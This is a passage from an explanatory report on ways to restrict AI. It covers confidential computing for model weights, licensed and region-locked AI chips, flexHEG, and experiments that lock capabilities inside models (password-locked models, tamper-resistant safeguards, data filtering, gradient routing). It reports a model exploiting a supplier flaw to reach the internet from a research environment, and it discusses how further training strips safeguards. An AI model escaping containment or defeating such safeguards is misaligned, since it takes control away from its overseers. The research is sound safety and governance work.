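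These products are sold mainly to protect the privacy of customers' data, so they are weaker evidence that a lock can keep weights from the owner of the machines, although the mechanism is largely the same. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same protection that guards users' questions. But a privacy system does not require this, because a provider can protect customers' questions perfectly while keeping an unencrypted copy of the weights on another disk.

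*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, says that the assurances for Google's version, Private AI Compute, are difficult to verify. Customers who cannot inspect the software learn from an attestation only that the machine is running what the provider approved.

Another obstacle is that not all AI chips support confidential computing. Google's TPU AI chips did not yet support it in October 2025, elsiejang1 reports. A month later Anthropic became the first leading AI company to have partnerships with all three of the largest American cloud companies. A developer that runs the same model on several kinds of chip has to protect it on each of them, because a thief will choose the least protected copy.

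Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say a developer could run a locked model on a customer's own premises. A bank could then keep its data in its own building while the developer kept the weights secret from the bank. The lock must be stronger than for cloud hosting, because the customer owns the machine, employs the people who maintain it and can keep visitors out.

### Briefcases at Los Alamos

OpenAI relied on physical custody to protect the weights of a model it delivered to the US government in 2025. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security officers, brought the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network with no outside connections. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced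 in August that Venado was running the model for national security research.

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* lists the users as researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the same three laboratories that developed the nuclear weapon locks. They did not need a similar lock for the model weights because the government already had guards, vetted staff and an isolated network. A machine on that network could not fetch a key from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI had no remote means of withholding the weights after delivery, though it may have encrypted the files for transport.

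Relying on custody was sensible because OpenAI trusted the laboratory, which had better physical security than OpenAI could have provided. The arrangement also resembles how American bombs in Europe were guarded before they had locks, except that the Los Alamos machine belonged to the government OpenAI wanted to help. Sending weights in briefcases would not be safe with a customer OpenAI distrusted.

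### An owner with physical access

Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their stated threat models, which list the attacks a product should withstand. Research published in 2025 showed that this exclusion matters in practice.

Chip makers can answer that they never promised otherwise. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack", a weaker goal than making it impossible. This answer is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre, where a dishonest technician has little time, works under cameras and could lose their job. It does not help a developer if the suspected thief owns the building and has as much time as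 the foreign government on Wiesner's list that has captured a bomb.

The simplest remedy is stricter custody. The draft SL5 standard would require two cleared people to be present whenever anyone enters the protected area, much like the rule for nuclear weapons. This would protect a developer's own sites, but a developer cannot realistically post guards in every customer's server room.

Another remedy is hardware that reacts to tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish enclosures that reveal tampering from enclosures that permanently disable the chip. A broken seal deters only an owner who expects an inspection and wants to keep looking honest, so Petrie and Aarne want the chip to disable itself before an owner who no longer cares about being caught can extract its secret keys. Thiergart and colleagues also call for protection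 against tampering, which may include erasing sensitive data.

The more advanced nuclear weapon locks work on the same principle, but a thief rarely has a second warhead to practise on, whereas anyone with enough money can buy more chips of the same type. Assuming a chip costs $40,000, an attacker with the draft standard's $1 billion budget could ruin a thousand of them for 4 per cent of that budget. Only the final attempt needs a chip approved to receive the key. OpenAI's proposal to encrypt weights for particular chips would help at that stage, because the developer could approve only chips in known buildings and withdraw approval from any that went missing.

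False alarms would also be more common than with warheads, because there are many more chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a false alarm rate of one per thousand chips per year would permanently disable 100 working chips each year. Petrie and Aarne therefore require false alarms to be rare. If a chip erased its keys instead of destroying itself, the developer could inspect it and load new keys. Either reaction also gives a saboteur an easy way to interrupt the service, as with weapons that disable themselves.

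Petrie and Aarne estimate that building protective features into leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that chips without them would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. An enclosure could be added to existing chips sooner, but it would be easier to defeat. Until the new hardware is widespread, a developer that puts valuable weights on the premises of a customer it distrusts is relying on protection that its makers do not claim will keep the weights secure.

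### What developers promise

In *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, an undated document about deploying its models abroad, OpenAI promises hardware-backed security and says that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval. It also says it will assess the risk of each new model before deployment, since some may be too dangerous for certain locations. OpenAI mentions insiders, supply chains, physical security and "advanced cyber risks" but does not specify how capable an attacker its measures should stop.

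That omission matters most abroad. RAND warned that protecting weights is much harder in a country whose intelligence services operate against organisations on their own soil. A host government can enter the data centre, pressure its staff and keep the hardware, so it has the kind of physical access that chip makers exclude. For a leading model in such a country, OpenAI's promise to review each deployment may be more valuable than the hardware, because it lets the company refuse a deployment.

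No published timetable puts SL5 into effect in 2026. The task force behind the draft standard wants companies to have the option by 2028 or 2029, meaning they could implement it within six months of deciding to. It has left open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. It thanks senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing but says this does not imply their endorsement. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has called for secure execution in chips and kill switches in AI clusters, so the company still sees these as things the industry needs to build.

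In summer 2026 OpenAI tightened its security mainly against its own models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes stricter isolation and continuous monitoring, which OpenAI introduced for two reasons. Tests indicated that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and a model had exploited a flaw in a supplier's product to reach the internet from a research environment. CPO Magazine reports that OpenAI now considers its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to a model's abilities, inadequate and in need of revision.

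Attestation offers little protection against this kind of attacker, because the approved program is running the approved weights and the danger comes from what the model does next. Other parts of the SL5 design, such as a network with no outside connections and a hard limit on outgoing data, are more useful because they restrict a model that tries to copy itself out as much as they restrict a human thief.

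## Engineering studies: AI chips that need permission to run

Encrypting a model's weights does not stop someone with enough AI chips from training a different model, or from running one whose weights are public. Several engineers have therefore proposed putting a lock on the chip. The lock would matter most after the chip leaves the seller's control, for example when a smuggler takes it to a country that is not allowed to buy it.

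The evidence is mainly designs and estimates, because most of these locks have no working prototype. Much of it comes from James Petrie and Onni Aarne, who favour the idea but write openly about its weaknesses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms from the published literature and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

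### Offline licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal design for offline licensing. A regulator issues a small file for one chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks by which a chip times its work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the public key for checking the signature.

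When the chip starts up, it checks that the licence is for that chip, that the regulator signed it, that the allowance makes sense and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used. It then records the licence as used and counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence. The licence can arrive by any route, including email, so the chip needs no internet connection. The licence has to run out by itself because an owner could block any command to switch the chip off.

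Petrie thinks a regulator should decide who gets licences, because a chip maker might grant them too freely to avoid bad publicity. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would let either the regulator or the chip maker issue them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats control of the signing key as the source of authority. Whoever can sign licences controls the chips, regardless of who the law says should decide, just as staff who hold the codes could unlock a nuclear weapon.

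The proposals differ on what an unlicensed chip can still do. Petrie's chip stops completely. According to Ansari, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed in a 2024 RAND paper that an unlicensed chip fall back to 1 per cent of its performance. At that level, 10,000 stolen chips would do the work of 100. Kulp and colleagues compared the restriction to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that keeps some processor features locked until the customer has a licence for them.

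### How long a licence should last

A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations before a 30-day licence runs out and the chip stops. A thief who took 10,000 such chips just after renewal could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The thief could therefore train a model in that class before the licences lapsed, even if the chips ran at only 40 per cent of full speed.

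A shorter licence gives the thief less use of the chips, but it harms honest owners more if the licensing service fails. The table assumes that the service fails for three days and that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which renew their licences on different days and hold no spares.

| Licence length | Most that 10,000 stolen chips could do | Chips stopped by the end of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ operations | 10,000 |
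| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | about 4,300 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | about 330 |

Petrie would let a chip store several licences so that an outage does not interrupt its work. But a thief who takes the chip also gets the spare licences, so a stolen chip holding two 15-day licences can run for as long as one holding a single 30-day licence. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator ever stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to issue new licences until it receives an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

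These figures matter for training, but running a finished model takes far less computation, roughly two operations per weight for each token. A single chip with a 30-day licence could in principle generate about 18 billion tokens from a public model with 70 billion weights. Even at RAND's 1 per cent, it could generate more than 180 million. Offline licensing is therefore a poor defence against a small group that only wants answers from an existing model.

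### From a firmware update to thousands of switches

The quickest way to introduce licences would be a firmware update. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to write and could reach chips, including some already sold, within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but do not show how much secure memory it has left for recording used licences. A firmware lock would be weak against someone who physically alters the chip. CNAS therefore proposes firmware licences as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, followed by chips that reveal tampering and eventually chips that resist it. It estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

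Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a much stronger lock made of thousands of small "security blocks" spread across each chip. Each block controls some minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right. It generates a random number and performs its function only after receiving a licence signed for that number. One successful attack is usually enough to defeat a computer system's defences, but here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

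Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari, judging by experience with smartcards, thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight allowance once designers add protection against known physical attacks. But even with four times as many transistors, the blocks would fill only 2 per cent of the chip, so size is unlikely to be the deciding problem. The cryptography is more worrying, because Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which NIST plans to deprecate after 2030, with a public key that nobody can change after manufacture. He suggests giving some blocks quantum-resistant methods and others a stored list of secrets that requires no cryptography, so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not unlock every block.

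### Limits on linking chips together

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In a scheme that Kulp and colleagues call the "Fixed Set", each chip could communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, and slowly with any chip outside it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* presents such limits as a way to relax restrictions on selling chips, because a buyer could use powerful chips without being able to combine them into a huge cluster. The regulator would have to decide how large the group can be and how slow outside connections should be.

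One suggested limit on the outside connection, which came out of a US Commerce Department request for comments, is one gigabyte per second. A model with ten billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a single connection of that speed could carry a full copy in 20 seconds. The machines used to train INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, transfers would take up less than 1 per cent of the training time. A model with a trillion weights would need more than half an hour per copy, so the limit would still be a serious obstacle unless developers found ways to send less data.

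Researchers are finding ways to train large models with less bandwidth. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual amount, and rates bandwidth limits built into the chip as speculative. A limit strict enough to stop the best of these methods might also stop climate models and other scientific work. Nobody seems to have worked out whether any limit could block the training without blocking the scientific work.

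### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The check can therefore show that a chip is near an approved landmark, but network delays usually limit its precision to roughly the size of a country.

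Ansari reports an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that setting up several dozen landmarks and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million. Ansari considers the software version feasible in the near term. Its main weakness is that the landmark identifies the chip by a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could respond in place of a chip that was somewhere else.

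Basic location verification only produces evidence, and an exporter or government then decides what to do about a chip that does not respond. What they should do is now in dispute over the Chip Security Act, American legislation on exported AI chips. Region locking goes further and disables or restricts a chip unless it is verified to be in an allowed area. This gives a lot of power to whoever runs the landmarks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a landmark could shut down a particular chip by not responding to it. The paper suggests letting chips verify their location anonymously or accept verification from landmarks in several countries.

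### Several signatures for one run

Chips could also refuse to start a large training run until several parties have signed it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described an early version in which two institutes, each worried that the other might be reckless, give each other some control over how they use a new AI technology. The simplest form is a computer that needs passwords from several users. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) extends shared control to running a finished model, and lists splitting the weights between the parties as one way to do this.

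*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites PALs as the precedent for requiring approval from several parties. The two-person rule is a closer precedent, because one person may know a PAL's whole code. The military required several people to agree by dividing codes and keys among its staff.

Delays in getting permission are also less dangerous for AI training than for nuclear weapons. Commanders feared that a code would not reach them in the middle of a nuclear war, when they might have minutes to act. A developer plans a large training run well in advance, so waiting some days for signatories to consider it costs money but does not risk losing a war. However, all the people who handle American nuclear codes serve one government, whereas the signatories to a training run might include a competitor or a hostile state with its own reasons for refusing.

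*Computing Power* acknowledges that a veto could concentrate enormous power in each party that holds it. The signatories would also need enough detail about the run to judge it, and the developer may regard that detail as a trade secret. According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not reply. If silence counts as refusal, one absent party can stop the work, but if it counts as consent, an attacker can get around a party's veto by cutting its connection.

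### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put a small supervising computer next to every AI chip. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that there be no workable way to bypass the supervising computer's check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

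The supervising computer, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read, encrypt, or block the instructions and data that go in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Makers of small cryptographic devices already sell enclosures with the highest US security rating, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. But an AI chip gives off much more heat than those devices, and its enclosure has to let that heat out.

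The design would be open source, so a government suspicious of its origin could inspect it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. Anyone trying to plant a hidden switch would then have to compromise two of them.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI chips receive their rules through firmware updates signed by a set number of approved parties, such as eight governments out of ten. A chip would have to install an update every three months or stop working. To prevent abuse, it could always fall back on a permanent set of minimal rules, which might allow any work on a small cluster. This would also keep a university laboratory running if the governments stopped agreeing on updates.

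The claimed uses include everything the simpler designs offer, along with some that only a programmable supervisor could provide:

- proving how much computation went into a model without revealing how the developer built it;
- proving that a data centre did not take part in a large training run, by accounting for all of its computing time;
- testing a model while hiding the weights from the tester and the test from the developer;
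- allowing a model to run only on named devices with its safeguards in place.

Counting the computation behind a model is difficult because chips exchange results, and a simple running total can count the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each message carry a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a cluster of a million chips, this list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

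A developer might also bring in a partly trained model disguised as ordinary data, which would restart the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding large amounts of unexplained data for about three months. With that delay, if the limit were 10²⁶ operations per run, chaining ten runs together to reach 10²⁷ would take more than two years. The hold would slow down cheating, but it would also inconvenience an honest company with new data that no auditor had approved.

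### Time and difficulty

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. By their figures, three of its four main parts (the enclosure, the processor and an accurate record of what the chips compute) would take a total of 38 to 78 person-years. The cost is small for an industry in which one training run can cost more. Getting chip makers to cooperate is harder, because they keep their designs secret and would have to build the result into their products.

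The flexHEG proposal aimed for the technology to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres, but its own estimates rule that out for hardware built into the chip. It estimates that chips with the new hardware would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a replacement network card and a tamper-evident enclosure to existing machines would be quicker, and the proposal estimates that the enclosure could be ready in one to three years. An early prototype, built from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, was not meant to meet the security requirements.

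By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues had also given up part of the original idea. Dalrymple had envisaged a chip that enforced agreed rules entirely by itself, so no authority needed to know who owned it or where it was. The group concluded that early versions could not do this, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody could justify complete trust in a device before it had been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. Petrie and colleagues now treat proving compliance to others as a major alternative to automatic enforcement. This makes the proposal more realistic, but also closer to ordinary arms control, where the consequences of cheating depend on what other states are willing to do.

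### What each design could stop

Jerome Wiesner's four objectives for a weapon lock also apply to AI chips. The deranged individual he wanted to guard against might be a rogue employee, and the forces under stress might be a company or government that breaks the rules because it fears losing a race. His other two objectives, legal and political control and protection against seizure, apply unchanged.

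| Design | Rogue employee | Legal and political control | Approved user under pressure | Seizure by a group or state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | No, the chips already have a licence | Yes | Only when the licence runs out | Limits smugglers; a state might defeat it |
| Cluster limit | Little | Partly | Only for runs too big for the approved group | Slows large training runs |
| Location check | No | Yes, as evidence | No | Shows that chips are missing; region locking could stop them |
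| Several signatures | Yes, for large runs | Yes | Yes, if outsiders hold some keys | Only if the chip resists tampering |
| FlexHEG | Yes, if a rule covers the run | Yes | Yes, if outsiders set the rules | Its aim, but unproven |

Legal and political control is the easiest objective for most of the designs to meet, because a government can use a lock to honour an agreement or enforce an export rule even if a very determined attacker could break it. Restraining an approved user under pressure depends mostly on who holds the keys, because a company that signs its own licences can sign itself another when it falls behind a competitor.

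### Objections and replies

Millions of AI chips are already in use without any of these locks. Petrie suggests that governments could require a firmware update, or make it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. Those incentives would probably work on a large cloud company, but they would not work on a smuggler, who has no warranty and does not expect to buy from the manufacturer again. For the chips that remain unlocked, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) relies on registration, monitoring of chip factories and searches by intelligence agencies for secret data centres. The American government owned every warhead it wanted to lock and still needed about fourteen years to equip those in Europe. Chips have many owners, but they become obsolete much faster than warheads, which is the best reason to think the problem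 would shrink.

A state could take a locked chip apart in a laboratory. Ansari replies that this work does not scale, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The reply is strong for locks on training, since training a leading model requires thousands of unlocked chips, but a thief can steal a model's weights by breaking just one approved chip that they pass through. The reply fails if a state corrupts the design or the factory, because one change then affects every chip produced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Ansari would settle for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material. That is enough for a country that admits inspectors, but not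 for smuggled chips that inspectors never see.

Honest owners would sometimes lose the use of their chips. A flaw in the lock could block legitimate work, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips in Petrie's design would stop permanently. He proposes keeping backups of the key in several places, issuing licences that last for days, and using satellite links or couriers in emergencies. Each backup also adds a place from which the key could be stolen, as it did with the unlock codes in military command centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that criminals, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, could use a remote off-switch to attack computing infrastructure. If hospitals or power companies depend on AI by then, such an attack could do more harm than most of the misuse the lock was supposed to prevent. Permanent minimal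 rules would reduce this danger, but if they had a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a correction.

Whoever sets the rules could also abuse them. A country that imports American chips with an American off-switch would depend on American goodwill for its computing, much as Pakistani officials feared with American warhead locks. To reduce this risk, Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose open designs and rules that several rival states must approve. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two hostile blocs could build the enclosures for the other's chips. They do not recommend this for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could use a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other. They would also like permanent limits on what future rules could demand, but they doubt that early versions could enforce such limits or that those in power would accept them. An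 importing country would be safest with a chip that can prove what it did but has no mechanism for forced updates, though such a chip would also be the least able to stop anyone from breaking the rules.

The most basic difficulty is telling a dangerous computation from a harmless one. A model that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. The designs therefore measure the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. This is reasonable for the largest general-purpose models, which only a few organisations can afford to train. It works badly for small specialised models and for fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training. A developer could also divide one large model into several smaller networks that work together, each below the computation limit.

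Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the frontier of AI, and would add inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to catch the rest. They also hope that researchers will learn to recognise dangerous training methods from the computation. Until that happens, a chip can limit how much someone computes, but cannot remove a particular dangerous ability from a model running within that limit.

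## Experiments: locking one capability inside a model

Most people who use a language model have no interest in making weapons, so locking the whole model burdens many people to stop a few. Locking one capability would leave the rest of the model open to everyone. A company that hosts a model can come close to this by applying different safeguards to different customers. Once the weights are published, people can run the model without going through the company, so the restriction has to be in the weights themselves.

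Researchers have tested four kinds of restriction. They have trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, trained models to keep their safeguards through further training, left dangerous material out of the training data, and confined an ability to one part of a model so that the developer can remove that part or supply it separately. The experiments use stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as Spanish, medicine or exam questions about viruses, partly because most of the models are too small to be dangerous.

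### Passwords in the prompt

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models with about seven billion weights to behave in two ways. With a password in the prompt, a model performed as well as it could on tasks that included 3,837 programming problems and 12,500 mathematics problems. Without the password, it imitated a much weaker model, usually one with a billion weights. Users with the password lost little performance, because the training preserved the strong behaviour.

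The group wanted to know whether a developer could discover an ability that its model does not normally show, rather than to build a lock for customers, so a lock that failed was good news for safety testers. In this and many other experiments, further training has restored abilities that researchers had locked.

According to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), training a finished model a little further usually puts a thin "wrapper" around its abilities but leaves them almost unchanged.

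### Safeguards trained to survive

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards harder to remove from the open model Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, simulates an attacker training the model further, then adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less effective while trying to preserve the model's general knowledge.

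They tested the result on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous in itself. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Scores after further training are averages over up to 26 different attempts to undo the safeguard.

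| Subject | Unprotected model | With TAR | With TAR, after further training | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

An older method called RMU did nearly as well as TAR in biosecurity at first, with a score of 31.2, but further training raised it to 64.9. TAR was a large improvement, but its biosecurity version lost 12.6 points of general knowledge, or about 30 per cent of the original model's margin above guessing. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After further training, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

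The result has not held up well. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations in which TAR resisted further training poorly and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left it out of their own comparison because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate. Tamirisa and colleagues had already noted that the protection depended on which attacks were used in training, and a real attacker can choose others.

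Until recently, each group also chose its own attacks, which made claims of durability hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

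They also fixed a flaw in WMDP's biology questions, 46 per cent of which could be answered correctly by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a second version in which the model could not compare the choices. A model that knew no biology could have beaten TAR's score of 28.1 by favouring long answers, so TAR may have partly damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions instead of removing the facts.

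On the version without visible choices, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their scores on unrelated tests did not measurably drop. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added afterwards could withstand. But that is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion tokens used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much and that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting good training material, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That is a real obstacle for a lone individual, but probably not for a state with its own laboratories.

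Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a gentler filter and achieved less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they report that it reduced a model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent with no significant loss elsewhere. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above 25, so two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. The classifier that did best on their artificial test documents was unhelpful on real ones, and adding it to the filter slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions.

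A stricter filter removes more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but 56 per cent of the documents it flags are harmless. Removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents can reduce this waste. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on medical knowledge and found that it suppressed that knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. In the largest models tested, it slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computation.

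Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse, and suggest that rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't require precise knowledge. They also tried teaching a model false biology, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised the model's score on the dangerous topics.

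### Parts that a developer can remove

Filtering gives a model one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants a second version for vaccine researchers has to train a second model. Gradient routing avoids this by sending what the model learns about a chosen subject into a chosen group of weights, which the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. After the deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error rose by 0.182 on text related to biological threats and by 0.032 on ordinary web text.

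Shilov and colleagues, working mainly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined knowledge of biology to a small part of each layer. After they deleted that part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain normal ability in the subject. A model trained without articles on biology or neighbouring subjects needed the same amount, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The method increased the cost of training by 5 or 6 per cent.

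Its main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some of the unwanted documents are unlabelled. In a smaller test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the rest of the model had learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled total. Once labelled examples have trained certain weights to handle Spanish, unlabelled examples mostly change those same weights.

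In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present the successor, GRAM, which is designed to give different users different abilities. They trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and the model did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one. Training five filtered models for comparison took five times as much computation.

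When the group labelled only half of the data, GRAM did better than filtering. With the relevant modules off, it predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, against 85 per cent for the filtered models. Roland and colleagues think even GRAM's score is this high because, in small models, much of it reflects general command of language, and the gap did widen as they went from 50 million to five billion weights. But their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of training material, 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

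### A secret key for public weights

The closest match to a coded lock is the tiered language model. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues built two, with 180 million and 650 million weights, for *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026). Anyone can run the published file as an ordinary model. Someone with the secret key can rearrange about 5 per cent of the weights to get a model with additional abilities. The key lists only which weights change places, so for the larger model it is about 13 kilobytes.

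With the key, the smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies the group had taught it. Without the key it recalled none, and further training on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the rest. Having 85 per cent of the key was hardly more useful than having 5 per cent. In other tests, the keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish and how to follow instructions, while the public version learned neither. The extra training took about 5 per cent more computation, and the public version of the smaller model needed about 6 per cent more training steps to match an ordinary model.

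These results are better than those for passwords in the prompt, but the group tried to extract only the biographies, not the language or the ability to follow instructions. The group offers no cryptographic proof, and it found statistical traces in the weights that might help a more determined attacker.

Key management would also be difficult. The developer has to choose the key before training, because rearranging an ordinary finished model destroys it. If one authorised user leaks the key, that key will permanently open every copy of the file. To change the key, the developer would have to train and publish a new model, and the old one would stay in circulation.

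### Hidden and absent abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task well. A prompt that includes a French dictionary would not show that a model can translate French, because the prompt supplies knowledge the model lacks. An ability is hidden from anyone who does not know a reasonable prompt that elicits it.

An absent ability is one the model never learned, or one whose weights the developer has deleted. Hidden and absent abilities may get the same low score in tests without the password or key, so a developer can't tell them apart from a low score alone. The amount of training needed to restore the ability is more informative. An attacker only has to undo whatever blocks a hidden ability, but restoring an absent one requires finding training material and training the model on it. In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring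 the hidden ability took 13 million tokens, compared with 92 million for the absent one.

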